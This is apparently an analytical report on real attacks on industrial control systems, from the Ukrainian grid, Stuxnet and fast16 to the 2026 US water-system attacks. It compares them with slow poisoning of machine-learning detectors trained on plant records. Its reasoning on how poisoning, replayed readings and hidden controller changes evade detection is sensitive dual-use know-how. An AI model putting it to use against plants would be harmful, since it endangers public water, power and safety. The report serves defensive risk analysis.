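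The Lviv intruders probably entered the network in April 2023, nine months before the attack, and stole login details late that year. That would have been enough time for the 90-day poisoning of the simple detector with a 30-day window, but they used the access to turn off the heat in midwinter. Dragos did not name a group, but it traced some connections to internet addresses in Moscow.

In April 2025, somebody fully opened a valve at a small dam near Bremanger in western Norway. About 500 extra litres of water a second flowed out for four hours before staff noticed. The riverbed could carry far more, and nobody was hurt. Norwegian investigators suspected that the attackers got in through a weak password on a control panel that anyone could reach over the internet. Norway's security service blamed pro-Russian hackers and said such operations are meant to spread fear. A video of the control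 panel had appeared on Telegram, so the attackers evidently wanted people to know about the attack.

The Polish attacks of 29 December 2025 were larger but had less effect on supply. CERT Polska, the national incident-response team, reported that the attackers hit more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat-and-power plant serving almost half a million customers. At the farms, they got in through internet-facing equipment with weak login protection, then damaged controllers and erased files. Grid operators lost contact with the farms, which kept generating electricity.

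At the heat-and-power plant, the intruders had been stealing data since March. Security software blocked their attempt to erase the plant's computers, and the heat stayed on. Analysts blame Russia but disagree about which group was responsible. CERT Polska pointed to a group that Western governments link to Russia's domestic security service, while Dragos and the security company ESET pointed to Sandworm or a group that overlaps with it.

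### CyberAv3ngers and controllers on the open internet

CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, began a campaign against US controllers in November 2023. The attackers reportedly shut down a pump on a drinking-water supply line at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, according to Sophos' *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems*. They also put anti-Israel messages on the controllers' screens.

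The campaign compromised at least 75 devices, according to the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory with six other US agencies. The attackers replaced the devices' working programs with their own code, and the agencies say that code is still turning up. The effects of a crude attack can therefore continue after news coverage ends if owners don't check their controllers.

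The same advisory describes a more capable campaign that an Iranian-affiliated group has run since at least March 2026. The attackers used the manufacturers' own programming software to connect to PLCs that owners had left open to the internet. They copied the control programs, then changed or deleted parts of them and falsified values on operators' screens. In some cases they disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so that equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning anyone. Some victims suffered disruption and financial loss.

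At one US victim, the attackers kept the parts of the program that ran downstream equipment but added instructions that overrode the safe operating limits. This suggests they understood the process, because they had to find the protective instructions and leave the rest working. Such a direct attack can stay hidden until the process crosses one of the overridden limits.

The advisory doesn't say outright that CyberAv3ngers carried out the 2026 campaign. *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, names the group and describes its shift from defacing screens to manipulating safety controls. *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), IntelFusions' news summary of that research, lists five of the attackers' server addresses. All five also appear in the advisory,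 so the advisory and Unit 42's research almost certainly describe overlapping activity.

#### The water attacks of July 2026

Four days after the agencies updated their advisory, attackers began hitting the more than 30 Minnesota water systems mentioned earlier. *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a notice by the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency, reports that the attackers changed the network addresses and passwords of exposed PLCs, which locked out the staff. At least one organisation also found altered control programs. Utilities in at least seven states reported incidents, and the effects included flooding and loss of water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes.

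Most of this required almost no process knowledge. An attacker who changes a password doesn't need to know which pump the PLC runs, and the physical result depends on what the device controls. The FBI and EPA also noticed that contractors had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, so an attacker who got into one utility could repeat the method at others.

In Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, the treatment plant's pump stopped. Workers took manual control and restored the flow in a couple of hours, while residents used water stored in a tank (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?*). In Clayton County, Georgia, pressure fell in a water system serving 300,000 people, and officials told residents to boil their water. Service returned within hours, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre's *Iran's Water Signal*.

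In Plymouth, Minnesota, the attackers cut the mobile connections to two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations. Staff ran the equipment by hand, and water levels and quality did not change, according to the security company LevelBlue's *Review of the July 2026 Cyberattacks Against U.S. Water and Wastewater Systems* (2026). Recovery was slower elsewhere. CISA referred to "sustained manual operations", as quoted in TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*.

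The identity of the July attackers is less certain. Officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that US intelligence agencies had assessed that Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks. The FBI and EPA named nobody. The targeted PLCs belonged to different product lines from those in the Iranian-affiliated campaign. LevelBlue thought this could mean a wider campaign, a separate attacker or indiscriminate scanning.

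Accounts differ on whether anyone claimed the attacks. McLaughlin wrote on 12 August that CyberAv3ngers had not claimed them, but *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the group had. A claim would prove little, because Iranian groups exaggerate what their attacks achieve, according to CSIS.

#### Patience in preparing the tools

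CSIS describes the water attacks as neither well planned nor sophisticated, but *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026), also from CSIS, calls them "months in the making". Unit 42's findings help reconcile these descriptions if CyberAv3ngers was responsible. The group spent 18 months building and rotating more than 65 rented servers, according to IntelFusions, and between March and June 2026 it added tools for about one more kind of industrial system each month. On one day in November 2025, nine of the servers probed 16 organisations 4,423 times.

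The attackers took a long time to prepare, but they could reuse that preparation. The same server and software work against any exposed controller of the right make, so they needed little time on each victim. Poisoners can't reuse their preparation in this way, because the records, the model and the retraining schedule differ from plant to plant.

The long preparation also doesn't mean that the attackers spent a long time inside any victim's network. CSIS describes access going back to January 2025, the earliest date in the FBI's lists of internet addresses. Those dates show when the attackers began using a server, and they could have entered any particular victim's network long afterward.

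#### Seven hundred supermarkets

In October 2026 an attack disrupted refrigeration at about 700 French supermarkets (Bosch, 2026, *French Supermarket Cyberattack Exposes Potential Risks for U.S. Grocers*). Nozomi Networks, which sells industrial security monitoring, reports in *French Supermarket Fridge Cyberattacks and the Risks of Internet-Connected OT* that the attackers hijacked refrigeration controllers exposed to the internet.

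Refrigeration is a simple process, and anyone knows that food spoils when it gets warm. Staff may have some hours to move the stock or restore the cooling. Poisoning a separate model at each of 700 shops would be far more work. If the shops shared one model, however, a single poisoned training set could affect them all, and poisoning would have some of the direct attack's advantage of scale.

### What the Siemens attackers used AI for

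NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (August 2026), published with four other US agencies, gives a more detailed account of how attackers use AI. It reports that the attackers used AI to write attack scripts from public information about the PLCs. The scripts were meant to gain entry, obtain login details and put PLCs out of service, among other aims. AI also let the attackers revise their code quickly.

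The attackers combined the AI-generated code with a freely available software library to make tools that looked like ordinary monitoring programs. These tools could read and change a PLC's memory, settings and control program. The attackers found targets through commercial services that scan the internet for exposed devices. The agencies describe AI as a programming aid and do not report that it chose which equipment to disrupt, predicted the physical result or ran an attack by itself.

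The agencies think the attackers were reading data from the PLCs to understand their targets and prepare for later disruption. The attackers also wrote data to some PLCs, possibly to test their tools. The advisory lists damage, safety incidents and lost production as possible consequences but reports none. TechInformed noted that the advisory does not attribute the activity to Iran or anyone else.

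This evidence supports the earlier expectation that AI would help direct attackers at least as much as poisoners. The agencies say AI greatly reduces the time and expertise needed to write a working tool for attacking PLCs. Writing such a tool used to be one of the harder parts of direct manipulation. The hard parts of slow poisoning are mostly not programming problems.

### Quick access, quick effects and quick repairs

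In most of the easier attacks, the intruders found a device on the open internet or used a valid login. McLaughlin reports that some of the devices in the July water attacks still had their original usernames and passwords. Even Sandworm, which prepared for months before the 2015 blackout in Ukraine, opened the breakers with stolen logins and the operators' own software.

Once the attackers had control, the speed of the effect depended on the physical process. Breakers open in a fraction of a second, pumps stop almost as quickly, and conditions in a tank or an apartment building change within hours. Slowly poisoning the simple detector took at least 90 days to produce a large shift, and a direct attack would still have to follow.

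Most of the effects were also brief. One morning in July 2026, attackers entered the drinking-water system at Saint-Noël, a small community in Quebec, at about 7:30. The operator noticed shortly after 8:00 and restored normal operation, and LevelBlue found no report of an interruption to the supply. Recovery took longest where attackers had damaged equipment or programs, or where the owner needed to be sure that a safety system was sound.

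Poisoning would not clearly cause a longer outage than these attacks did, though their short effects might lead an attacker who wanted a long one to try something else. If a poisoned controller stopped a pump, staff could start it by hand, as they did in Braham. The advantage of poisoning would be harm that staff don't recognise as harm, such as wasted energy or faster wear.

### Whether the attackers needed anything subtler

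Direct manipulation is often blunt, and victims often notice it within minutes. That is a serious drawback for attackers who need to stay hidden, but most of these attackers either wanted people to notice or had no reason to mind. A blackout is visible by nature. The pro-Russian hackers in Norway and the group that claimed the Saint-Noël attack both had videos of their access to show. CSIS argues that the psychological effect was a central purpose of the Iranian operations, and slowly making a model less accurate would not have had that effect.

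Speed mattered too. CSIS contrasts quick, opportunistic attacks, which suit the pace of a war, with tailored capabilities that can take years to develop. An attacker who wanted to respond to an airstrike within days could not count on a plant retraining its model in that time.

If Slowik is right, the 2016 grid attack and Triton are exceptions, because the attackers needed operators to trust protection that no longer worked. The attackers who overrode safe limits at a US victim in 2026 may have had a similar aim. In all three cases, the attackers tried to achieve whatever subtlety they needed by manipulating controllers, relays or safety equipment directly.

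These examples also weaken the claim that direct attacks are always noticed quickly. Staff at the Saudi plant blamed the first trip on a mechanical fault, which gave the intruders about two more months. A hidden change to a control program can remain in place until somebody compares the program with a trusted copy. The change also works as soon as the attacker installs it, whereas a poisoned model may change again with each retraining.

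In the recorded attacks, direct manipulation served attackers who wanted disruption, fear or a dangerous failure. But the record is biased towards such visible aims. An attacker who wanted a plant to perform slightly badly for years would be less likely to appear in it, because the losses would be gradual and unexplained.

### What safety systems and manual operation can stop

An SIS responds to the state of the process, whatever caused it. Suppose the level in the tank from the earlier example is normally 2.00 metres and an independent switch shuts the inlet at 3.00 metres. The switch shuts the inlet whether an intruder has rewritten the PLC's program, a poisoned controller has learned the wrong response or a pump has failed.

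The switch reduces the chances of success for both poisoning and direct manipulation, so it does not make poisoning the more attractive choice. Suppose an intruder has a 20% chance of disabling the SIS. A direct attacker who already controls the pump has a 20% chance of causing the overflow. A poisoner must also keep access for 20 months. If the chance of that is 36%, the poisoner's chance of causing the overflow is about 7%, even if everything else goes right.

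Safety systems do not prevent several kinds of harm. A poisoned controller could make the tank swing between 1.20 and 2.80 metres all day, wearing out the pump without the level reaching the switch. An attacker who only wants to stop production may even want the safety system to trip, as the simulated Tennessee Eastman attacks showed. The protection is also much weaker if it shares a sensor, a network or a controller with the equipment it protects. In the 2026 campaign, the attackers disabled shutdown and alarm logic stored in the PLCs. They could not have disabled an independent mechanical switch. The Siemens advisory includes controllers built for safety functions among the targeted models, so separate safety equipment needs protection too.

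Manual operation also limits the damage, by letting people bypass the computers that an attacker has taken over. The FBI and EPA found that how badly the July attacks affected a utility depended partly on its ability to switch to manual operation. They also received reports of flooding, so CSIS goes too far in crediting manual control and backup water with preventing severe effects such as flooding. But the quick recoveries in Braham and Plymouth support the broader point that manual operation limits the damage.

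The same response would stop a learned controller from moving equipment, if somebody realised the controller was at fault. In Braham the stopped pump made the problem obvious. An optimiser that wasted 2% of a plant's electricity would give operators no such signal, so they might never switch it off. Being hard to notice is poisoning's strongest advantage over the attacks described here, and it applies mainly to harm within the plant's normal limits.

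Operators also need true readings to run a plant by hand. A falsified archive doesn't change the readings they see, but if the intruder is falsifying the sensor's output, operators may make the same mistake as the model and will need an independent gauge.

Recovery can fail if the plant restores the attacker's changes from a backup. The FBI and EPA tell utilities to check that a backup contains no malicious logic before they use it. A plant with a poisoned model would also have to check its training data, because retraining on the falsified records could reproduce the fault. Checking a control program against a trusted copy is usually easier than checking a year of sensor readings, so a poisoned model might take longer to repair even if it had done less harm.

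### The cases compared

| Case | Who is blamed | Preparation | Process knowledge shown | What changed and the physical effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Sandworm (Russia) | Six months or more | Moderate: operators' software at three companies | Breakers opened; about 225,000 customers lost power | Within about 6 hours; full remote control took months |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Sandworm | – | High: substation equipment and protective relays | Breakers opened; about a fifth of Kyiv's consumption cut | Just over an hour |
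| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Russian state research institute | Almost a year before reaching the SIS workstation | High: internal workings of the SIS | SIS code altered; two safety shutdowns | About a week after the second shutdown |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Sandworm | About four months | Moderate: one supervisory system | Breakers opened; power outage | – |
| CyberAv3ngers, 2023 | Iran's Revolutionary Guard | – | Low | Programs replaced and screens defaced; one pump reportedly stopped | Malicious code still turning up in 2026 |
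| FrostyGoop, Lviv, 2024 | No named group; some links to Moscow addresses | About nine months | Moderate: heating controllers | Inaccurate measurements; more than 600 buildings lost heat | Almost two days |
| Norwegian dam, 2025 | Pro-Russian hackers | – | Low | Valve fully opened; no damage | Four hours |
| Polish energy sites, 2025 | Russia; group disputed | About nine months at the heat plant | Low to moderate | Controllers damaged; contact with farms lost, but power and heat continued | – |
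| PLC campaign, 2026 | Iranian-affiliated group | 18 months building servers | Moderate or high at one victim | Shutdown and alarm logic disabled; some disruption and financial loss | – |
| US water systems, July 2026 | Iran suspected | – | Mostly low | Staff locked out of PLCs; some pressure loss and flooding | Hours in Braham and Clayton County; longer manual operation elsewhere |
| Siemens PLCs, August 2026 | Nobody named | Still under way | Attackers were gathering it | Data read and written; no physical effect reported | – |
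| French supermarkets, October 2026 | – | – | – | Refrigeration controllers hijacked; about 700 shops disrupted | – |

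## Precedents for slow and hidden sabotage

Most of the attackers described so far wanted quick results, but a few saboteurs have taken years. The malware Stuxnet strained centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, and an even older program called fast16 falsified engineers' calculations. Some company insiders have also kept up false records for years. There is no public evidence that any of them set out to poison a model's training data, but their cases show what slow sabotage requires and when people have been willing to do it.

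### Stuxnet's two versions

The Stuxnet malware attacked Iran's Natanz plant, which enriched uranium in gas centrifuges, machines whose rotors spin at very high speed. The United States and Israel created Stuxnet, according to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*. The centrifuges ran in linked groups of 164, called cascades.

Langner (2013) showed in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that Stuxnet contained two very different attacks, and that the earlier one was about ten times as complex as the later one. Most accounts describe the later version, which came to light in 2010.

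| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| First trace | Somebody sent it to a public malware scanner in November 2007 | Its makers compiled it in June 2009 |
| What it changed | Valves, so that gas pressure rose | Rotor speed |
| What operators would see | Recorded normal readings, replayed | Old values that no longer updated |
| Interval between attacks | About 30 days or more | About a month |
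| Length of an attack | Up to a little over two hours | 15 or 50 minutes |
| How it spread | Through infected engineering files | By itself, over local networks and USB sticks |

*Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues for the security company Symantec, describes how the earlier version of Stuxnet worked. The malware waited until the plant had been running steadily, which could take about 30 days. It then recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and replayed them while it closed valves. Afterwards it reset itself and started waiting again. It was therefore attacking about 0.3% of the time, so an engineer who inspected the plant on an ordinary day would have found nothing wrong with the process.

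This was a replay attack, the easier alternative to poisoning a detector. The false readings hid the attack from operators watching their screens and from any alarm software that used the same readings. If a data historian had stored them, a model trained on its records would have learned from false data, but probably without much harm, because copies of normal readings would barely have changed what the model learned as normal. The clearest sign of tampering would have been the repetition, since a two-hour attack contained the same 21 seconds of readings about 350 times.

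### Damage that looked like bad equipment

Iran's centrifuges were an obsolete design that often broke. Iranian engineers had built a protection system that isolated a failing centrifuge and let the rest of the cascade keep running. Each isolated centrifuge appeared as a grey dot on the control-room screens. Langner points out that grey dots appear even in official press photographs of the plant, so a few more would not have alarmed anyone.

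Langner thinks the attackers deliberately kept the damage low. The earlier version closely monitored the pressure and the state of the centrifuges, which would have been unnecessary if the aim had been to destroy as many as possible. The likely aim was to strain the rotors so that they would break early, perhaps long after the attack ended. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) reaches a similar view from the choice of targets. The malware attacked six of the 18 cascades in a section of the plant, which could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operator suspicious.

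McDonald and colleagues put more weight on how severe the attack could have been. The code allowed pressure to reach five times the normal level, which could significantly damage the equipment and even turn the gas solid. The attackers may have wanted gradual wear but accepted some risk of a disaster in the cascades they targeted.

Sabotage is harder to notice when equipment already fails often. If machines fail independently at an average of *λ* a month, the monthly total typically varies by about √*λ* in either direction. In a plant that normally loses 100 machines a month, the typical variation is 10, so any total between 80 and 120 looks ordinary. A saboteur who breaks 15 more each month stays within that range about two-thirds of the time. In a plant that normally loses four machines a month, 15 more would be obvious.

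Normal variation hides the sabotage less well over a whole year. The normal total would be 1,200, with a typical variation of about 35, and the saboteur would have added 180. An engineer who compared that year with an earlier year without sabotage would see that something had changed, but not what. Slow poisoning has the same weakness, because the accumulated changes show up in a comparison with an old copy of the data even if each step passes a comparison with last month's.

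Outside analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security noticed unusual breakage at Natanz. Their December 2010 report, *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, estimated that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. The institute thought this was more than expected, even for machines that often failed, and that Stuxnet could have been the cause.

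### What the patience cost and what it bought

The attackers spent about two years preparing Stuxnet. In November 2005 they registered the internet addresses it would later use to receive updates. A test in the United States in early 2006 showed that the sabotage could work, and a Dutch mole installed the malware in Iran in autumn 2007, according to Zero Day. Stuxnet then went undetected for about three years.

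Langner argues that the attackers must have rehearsed on a working copy of a cascade filled with uranium gas, because empty centrifuges respond quite differently. They also needed detailed knowledge of the plant's design, which nobody could have learned from its network traffic and computer files alone. Green and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their much smaller water system.

This knowledge could go out of date. The earlier version was so specific to Natanz that a change in the number of centrifuges per cascade would have made it useless, and Iran later made such changes. A poisoner faces a similar risk each time a plant replaces a sensor or redesigns its model.

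The benefit is much harder to establish than the effort. Langner estimated that Stuxnet set Iran's programme back by two years, but wrote that the outcome was unclear because nobody outside knew how many controllers it had infected. Problems at the plant in 2009 could have had other causes. McDonald and colleagues likewise could not tell whether the earlier version had succeeded.

In summer 2010, Iran had about 4,000 centrifuges running and another 5,000 in stock. Langner estimated that destroying all the running machines at once would have set Iran back no more than two years. Slow damage could cause the same delay and also make Iran's engineers doubt their own competence. This is the best argument for slow sabotage in the Stuxnet case, though it depends on an estimate that nobody has been able to check.

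The attackers seem to have lost patience. Within about two years, a well-funded team replaced a weapon that was very hard to detect with a simpler version that was much easier to discover. The later version spread by itself, used several previously unknown flaws in Windows, and slowed the rotors almost to a stop, which staff in the hall could have heard. McDonald and colleagues took the change of strategy as a sign that the earlier version had not fully met its goals. Langner suspected that new people had taken charge and cared less about secrecy.

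### How close Stuxnet came to slow poisoning

Stuxnet resembles slow poisoning in its aims. The attackers accepted small effects spread over a long period, hid them behind false data and relied on engineers to attribute them to something other than sabotage.

Stuxnet directly changed what the plant's controllers did and, as Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* explains, hid the altered code from anyone who inspected them. The attackers therefore didn't have to wait for a plant to retrain a model.

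Stuxnet also reduced the need for lasting access. Its designers expected the target network to have no internet connection, so they built the malware to act without instructions. Langner notes that they could not have called it off. Once it was inside a controller, nobody had to log in again, which avoids much of the risk that an intruder working by hand accumulates each month.

Someone could automate the falsification of records too, but the program would be harder to leave unattended. Stuxnet could read the valves and pressures it was manipulating, whereas a program that altered sensor readings would have no comparable way to check its effect on the model, especially if a vendor trained the model elsewhere. It could easily change the data too quickly and set off alerts, or too slowly and achieve nothing.

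### fast16 and the false calculations

A second piece of malware from the same period comes closer to poisoning, because it gave people wrong information without damaging any equipment. The security company SentinelOne published the first analysis, *fast16*, in April 2026. The malware altered engineering software while that software was running, which introduced small, systematic errors into the results. It also spread to other computers on the same network, so that an engineer who repeated the calculation on a second machine would get the same wrong answer.

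SentinelOne could not confirm which software fast16 targeted. A month later, Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) confirmed two targets, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate events such as car crashes and explosions. The malware interfered only with simulations of high-explosive detonations, and its settings matched the design of nuclear weapons. Both programs would have given correct results in ordinary engineering work.

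Zero Day reports that the false results were meant to make engineers think successful designs had failed and waste time fixing a problem that didn't exist. Symantec's analysts are less certain and say users could have seen false failures, false successes or just odd results. They think any of these would probably have delayed a weapon.

It is also uncertain how well the deception worked. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told Zero Day that engineers would probably not have found a reduction of 1 to 5% unusual. But fast16 changed single values and left related ones alone, and Symantec points out that an expert might have noticed the mismatch. A poisoner who falsifies the readings of one of many linked sensors faces the same risk of detection.

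fast16 contained separate code for up to ten versions of the simulation programs, and its makers seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests that engineers had blamed the simulation software and gone back to an earlier release, which the attackers then targeted as well. If so, the attackers kept track of which versions their victims used over several years, which would have required a steady supply of intelligence. A poisoner would similarly need to know when a plant had changed its model.

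#### How strong the evidence is

Two companies examined fast16's code and agree on its main purpose, so the evidence for what it was built to do is strong. The evidence that anybody used it is indirect. Its name appears in a leaked tool from the US National Security Agency, in a list that helped the agency's hackers recognise other programs on computers they had broken into. The entry for fast16 reads "Nothing to see here – carry on". The agency would have had little reason to list a program that was never deployed, and fast16's support for so many software versions also suggests real use. No victim has come forward, and nobody has shown that it delayed a weapon.

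Iran is the most likely target because researchers there used both simulation programs at the time. But Albright told Zero Day that North Korea and possibly Syria could not be ruled out.

The sources also disagree about fast16's age relative to Stuxnet. SentinelOne puts fast16 at least five years before Stuxnet, Symantec puts it about two years before, and Zero Day calls them contemporary. Fast16 was compiled in August 2005, so the gap depends mostly on whether one counts from Stuxnet's discovery in 2010, its release in 2007 or the start of its development in about 2005.

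fast16 changes how much weight the lack of known poisoning cases can bear. More than 20 years passed between the day its makers compiled it and the first public account of what it did. A copy had been available to security researchers since 2017, and almost no antivirus program flagged it. A researcher who found that copy in 2019 couldn't work out its purpose for years and eventually used AI to do so, according to Zero Day. This history suggests that the earlier guess of a 10% chance that a hidden campaign becomes public may be too high. AI may now bring more old cases to light, but only where somebody has kept the malware or the records.

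fast16 still differs from slow poisoning in what it altered. It changed the calculation and left the stored data alone, so a clean copy of the software would have given correct results immediately. What could have lasted was the engineers' mistaken belief about their design. They would have learned from false results much as a model learns from false records, and removing the malware would not have corrected what they had learned.

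SentinelOne notes that checking the calculation on a separate system would have defeated the sabotage. The equivalent for a plant is an independent copy of its sensor readings, kept where an intruder in the historian cannot reach it.

### Why these targets justified the wait

Both campaigns appear to have had a single target that mattered enormously to the attackers. Iran had one main enrichment plant in operation, so it was worth spending two years studying a site that had no substitute. The same effort would make little sense against a town's waterworks unless that particular town mattered.

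An open attack, such as an air strike, could also have started a war. According to Zero Day, both programs were meant to slow Iran down long enough to bring it back to negotiations. Small, unexplained failures could provide that delay, so a visible disaster was unnecessary.

As circumstances changed, the United States and Israel moved from secret sabotage to open attack, and by 2026 they had bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The bombing has not eliminated the programme either, as Zero Day notes, so it doesn't prove that the patient approach was wrong. The change does suggest that states sabotage in secret when they are unwilling to accept the consequences of attacking openly, and that they may stop hiding once they are willing.

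Langner expected few others to copy the whole approach. He thought later attackers would be more likely to trade precision and reliability for many easy targets, because ordinary plants use similar equipment from a few manufacturers. The attacks on water systems in July 2026 fit that forecast well.

### Insiders with a grievance

Employees and contractors already know the process, have legitimate accounts, and don't raise suspicion by being there. An outside poisoner has to work for these advantages, so an insider who wanted to do harm slowly would be in a better position than almost any intruder.

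The best-known insider attack on a water system was conspicuous. The council of Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia, had turned down a job application from a man who had worked for the contractor that installed its radio-controlled sewage equipment. Between February and April 2000 he interfered with the pumping stations by radio at least 46 times, and about 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel.

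The attack lasted weeks partly because staff mistook the first failures for faults in a new system. An engineer who studied the radio messages concluded that a person was causing them. Police then stopped the man's car and found a computer and radio equipment. He received a two-year prison sentence. The staff's mistake gave him time, as a similar mistake may have done for the makers of Stuxnet, but investigators gained more evidence with each new spill.

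A former employee sabotaged a rural water plant in Ellsworth County, Kansas, with much less effort. The water district had hired him in January 2018, and his duties included monitoring the plant remotely after hours. He resigned a year later, according to *Kansas Man Pleads Guilty to Water Facility Tampering* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Kansas). On 27 March 2019, he logged in and shut the plant down.

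Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) says that the man used his mobile phone and a shared password that the district had not changed after he left. He also turned off one of the filters. A customer service specialist at the utility said that the drinking water was unaffected. Audacy's *Man pleads guilty to shutting down rural Kansas water system* reports that he told investigators he had been too drunk to remember the night, and that the plea agreement called for a year in jail. If his account is true, he had no plan, so the case is not an example of patient sabotage.

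The Kansas case still helps in judging how well an insider could hide. The laboratory's analysts counted 56 traces that defenders might have observed before the shutdown and rated 48 as easy to perceive. But they thought defenders were unlikely to have treated the login as malicious, because several people shared the account. Staff noticed when the plant stopped. Someone who used that login to alter a few stored readings would have left similar traces, but no shutdown would have prompted staff to investigate them.

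### Insiders who kept false records for years

The longest-lasting falsifications come from people who wanted their plants to look better than they were. Southern Water, a water company in southern England, manipulated the sampling of its treated wastewater between 2010 and 2017. Treatment works had to provide samples on set days. Staff stopped the outflow from some works on those days, for instance by removing wastewater in tankers, so there was nothing to test.

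The practice became public when the Environment Agency opened a criminal investigation and Ofwat, the industry's financial regulator, began its own in 2017. Ofwat announced £126 million in penalties and customer rebates in 2019. In a separate criminal case, a court fined the company £90 million in 2021 for thousands of illegal sewage discharges.

Kobe Steel, a Japanese metal producer, admitted in 2017 that staff had falsified quality data, including the measured strength of some products. The company's internal checks had uncovered the practice, and its later investigation traced some of the misconduct back to the 1970s. More than 600 customers had received affected products.

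These cases show that false industrial data can survive for seven years, or for several decades, in companies with engineers, auditors and demanding customers. A poisoner attacking the simple detector with a one-year training window would need about three years, so the time required does not by itself make slow poisoning implausible.

But the falsifiers had advantages that an outside intruder would lack. Their colleagues took part or looked away, so the falsifiers did not need to deceive the people who knew the process best. They also had to pass only occasional checks of a limited number of results. An intruder who falsifies a sensor has to produce believable values every second, and the staff who see those values have no reason to cover up the falsification.

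The falsifiers also had a different aim. They wanted to pass an inspection or ship a product, and any effect on a model would have been an accident. Such an accident could realistically happen. Suppose a metal plant trains a soft sensor to estimate strength from furnace temperature and rolling speed, using laboratory results as the correct answers. If staff have raised the results by 5% for one batch in ten, the average in the training data rises by only 0.5%. But if those are the batches that failed, the training data may contain no examples of weak product, and the model would be least reliable for the batches the plant most needs to catch.

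An engineer who later found the fault would struggle to tell this from an attack. The false values would have come from authorised accounts and would agree with the plant's official reports, and some would be older than the model.

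## Which attackers would have reason to choose it

An intruder who can change a plant's records can often use the same access to steal data, encrypt servers or move on to the controllers, so poisoning has to offer something those alternatives don't. Two theories of how attackers choose suggest that few would find it worth the effort. One is based on states' covert operations and the other on mass attacks against ordinary computers.

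### What covert operations trade away

*The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) treats hacking as a form of subversion, which means secretly exploiting a system to turn it against its owner. Subversion is cheaper and less risky than war, but it limits three things an attacker wants: speed, intensity and control. Speed is how soon the effect comes after the work starts. Intensity is how severe the effect is and how many targets it reaches. Control includes control over the victim's system and over the effects of manipulating it.

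Maschmeyer argues that, other things being equal, a gain in speed, intensity or control tends to reduce the other two. An attacker who hurries has less time to learn the system and makes more mistakes, and one who reaches more machines gives more people a chance to notice. Maschmeyer tested his argument on five operations against Ukraine that investigators attribute to Russia.

| Operation | Months of work | Effect | What limited it |
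|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 | Computers down for up to 20 hours | Staff restored them from backups before the vote |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 | Blackout of about six hours | Staff switched to manual control |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 | Blackout of 75 minutes | The component meant to cause lasting damage failed |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 | About 500,000 computers disabled in Ukraine | The malware spread out of control |
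| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 | About 200 targets disrupted | The attackers restricted its spread |

Maschmeyer found a measurable strategic gain only from NotPetya, malware that destroyed data and spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The malware cut Ukraine's economic output for the year by about 0.5%. But it also reached organisations in 65 countries, including a Russian state oil company, and the United States responded with sanctions.

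Five operations, four of them by Sandworm, are weak evidence for a general rule. The 31 months before the second blackout include the 19 before the first, and Sandworm needed only about four months for its 2022 blackout. The cases are better evidence that long preparation often achieves little. Maschmeyer also found that all the electricity companies attacked in 2015 had discovered the intrusion months earlier and done nothing about it, so luck, more than stealth, let the attackers stay so long.

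Most slow operations gain some control because the attackers use the time to learn the system. A poisoner spends much of that time waiting for the plant to retrain its model, and even then controls only some of the data the model learns from. Poisoning therefore gives up speed without gaining much control. What the plant allows the model to do also limits how intense the effects of poisoning can be.

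Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”*, accepted these trade-offs but argued that secrecy is a fourth variable, which attackers can have more or less of. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replied that secrecy is a precondition for all such operations. Maschmeyer's view seems right for a blackout, because the attackers need secrecy only until the breakers open. Healey's fits better for an attacker who wants a plant to waste energy for years, because more secrecy means more waste. Slow poisoning makes sense mainly for the second kind of attacker.

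Healey also objected that Maschmeyer judged operations one at a time, when small effects can add up and a single intrusion can reach thousands of organisations. Russian intelligence, for example, got into 18,000 through software from the company SolarWinds. A poisoner could get similar reach through a vendor that trains one model for many plants. Maschmeyer answered that greater scale brings a greater risk of losing control. It could also make the poisoning more likely to be discovered, because customers at every affected plant would ask the vendor what had gone wrong.

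### Old methods while they still work

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, explain attackers' choices by cost. Developing a new exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw, takes a large initial effort, whereas reusing an old one costs little. Owners gradually patch the flaw, so if an exploit works on *N* machines at first and owners patch at a rate *λ*, it still works on

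*N*e^(−*λt*)

machines after time *t*. If owners patch 90% of a million machines in six months, the attacker still has 100,000 targets without doing any new work. A new exploit pays only when the extra machines it reaches would bring in more than it costs to develop.

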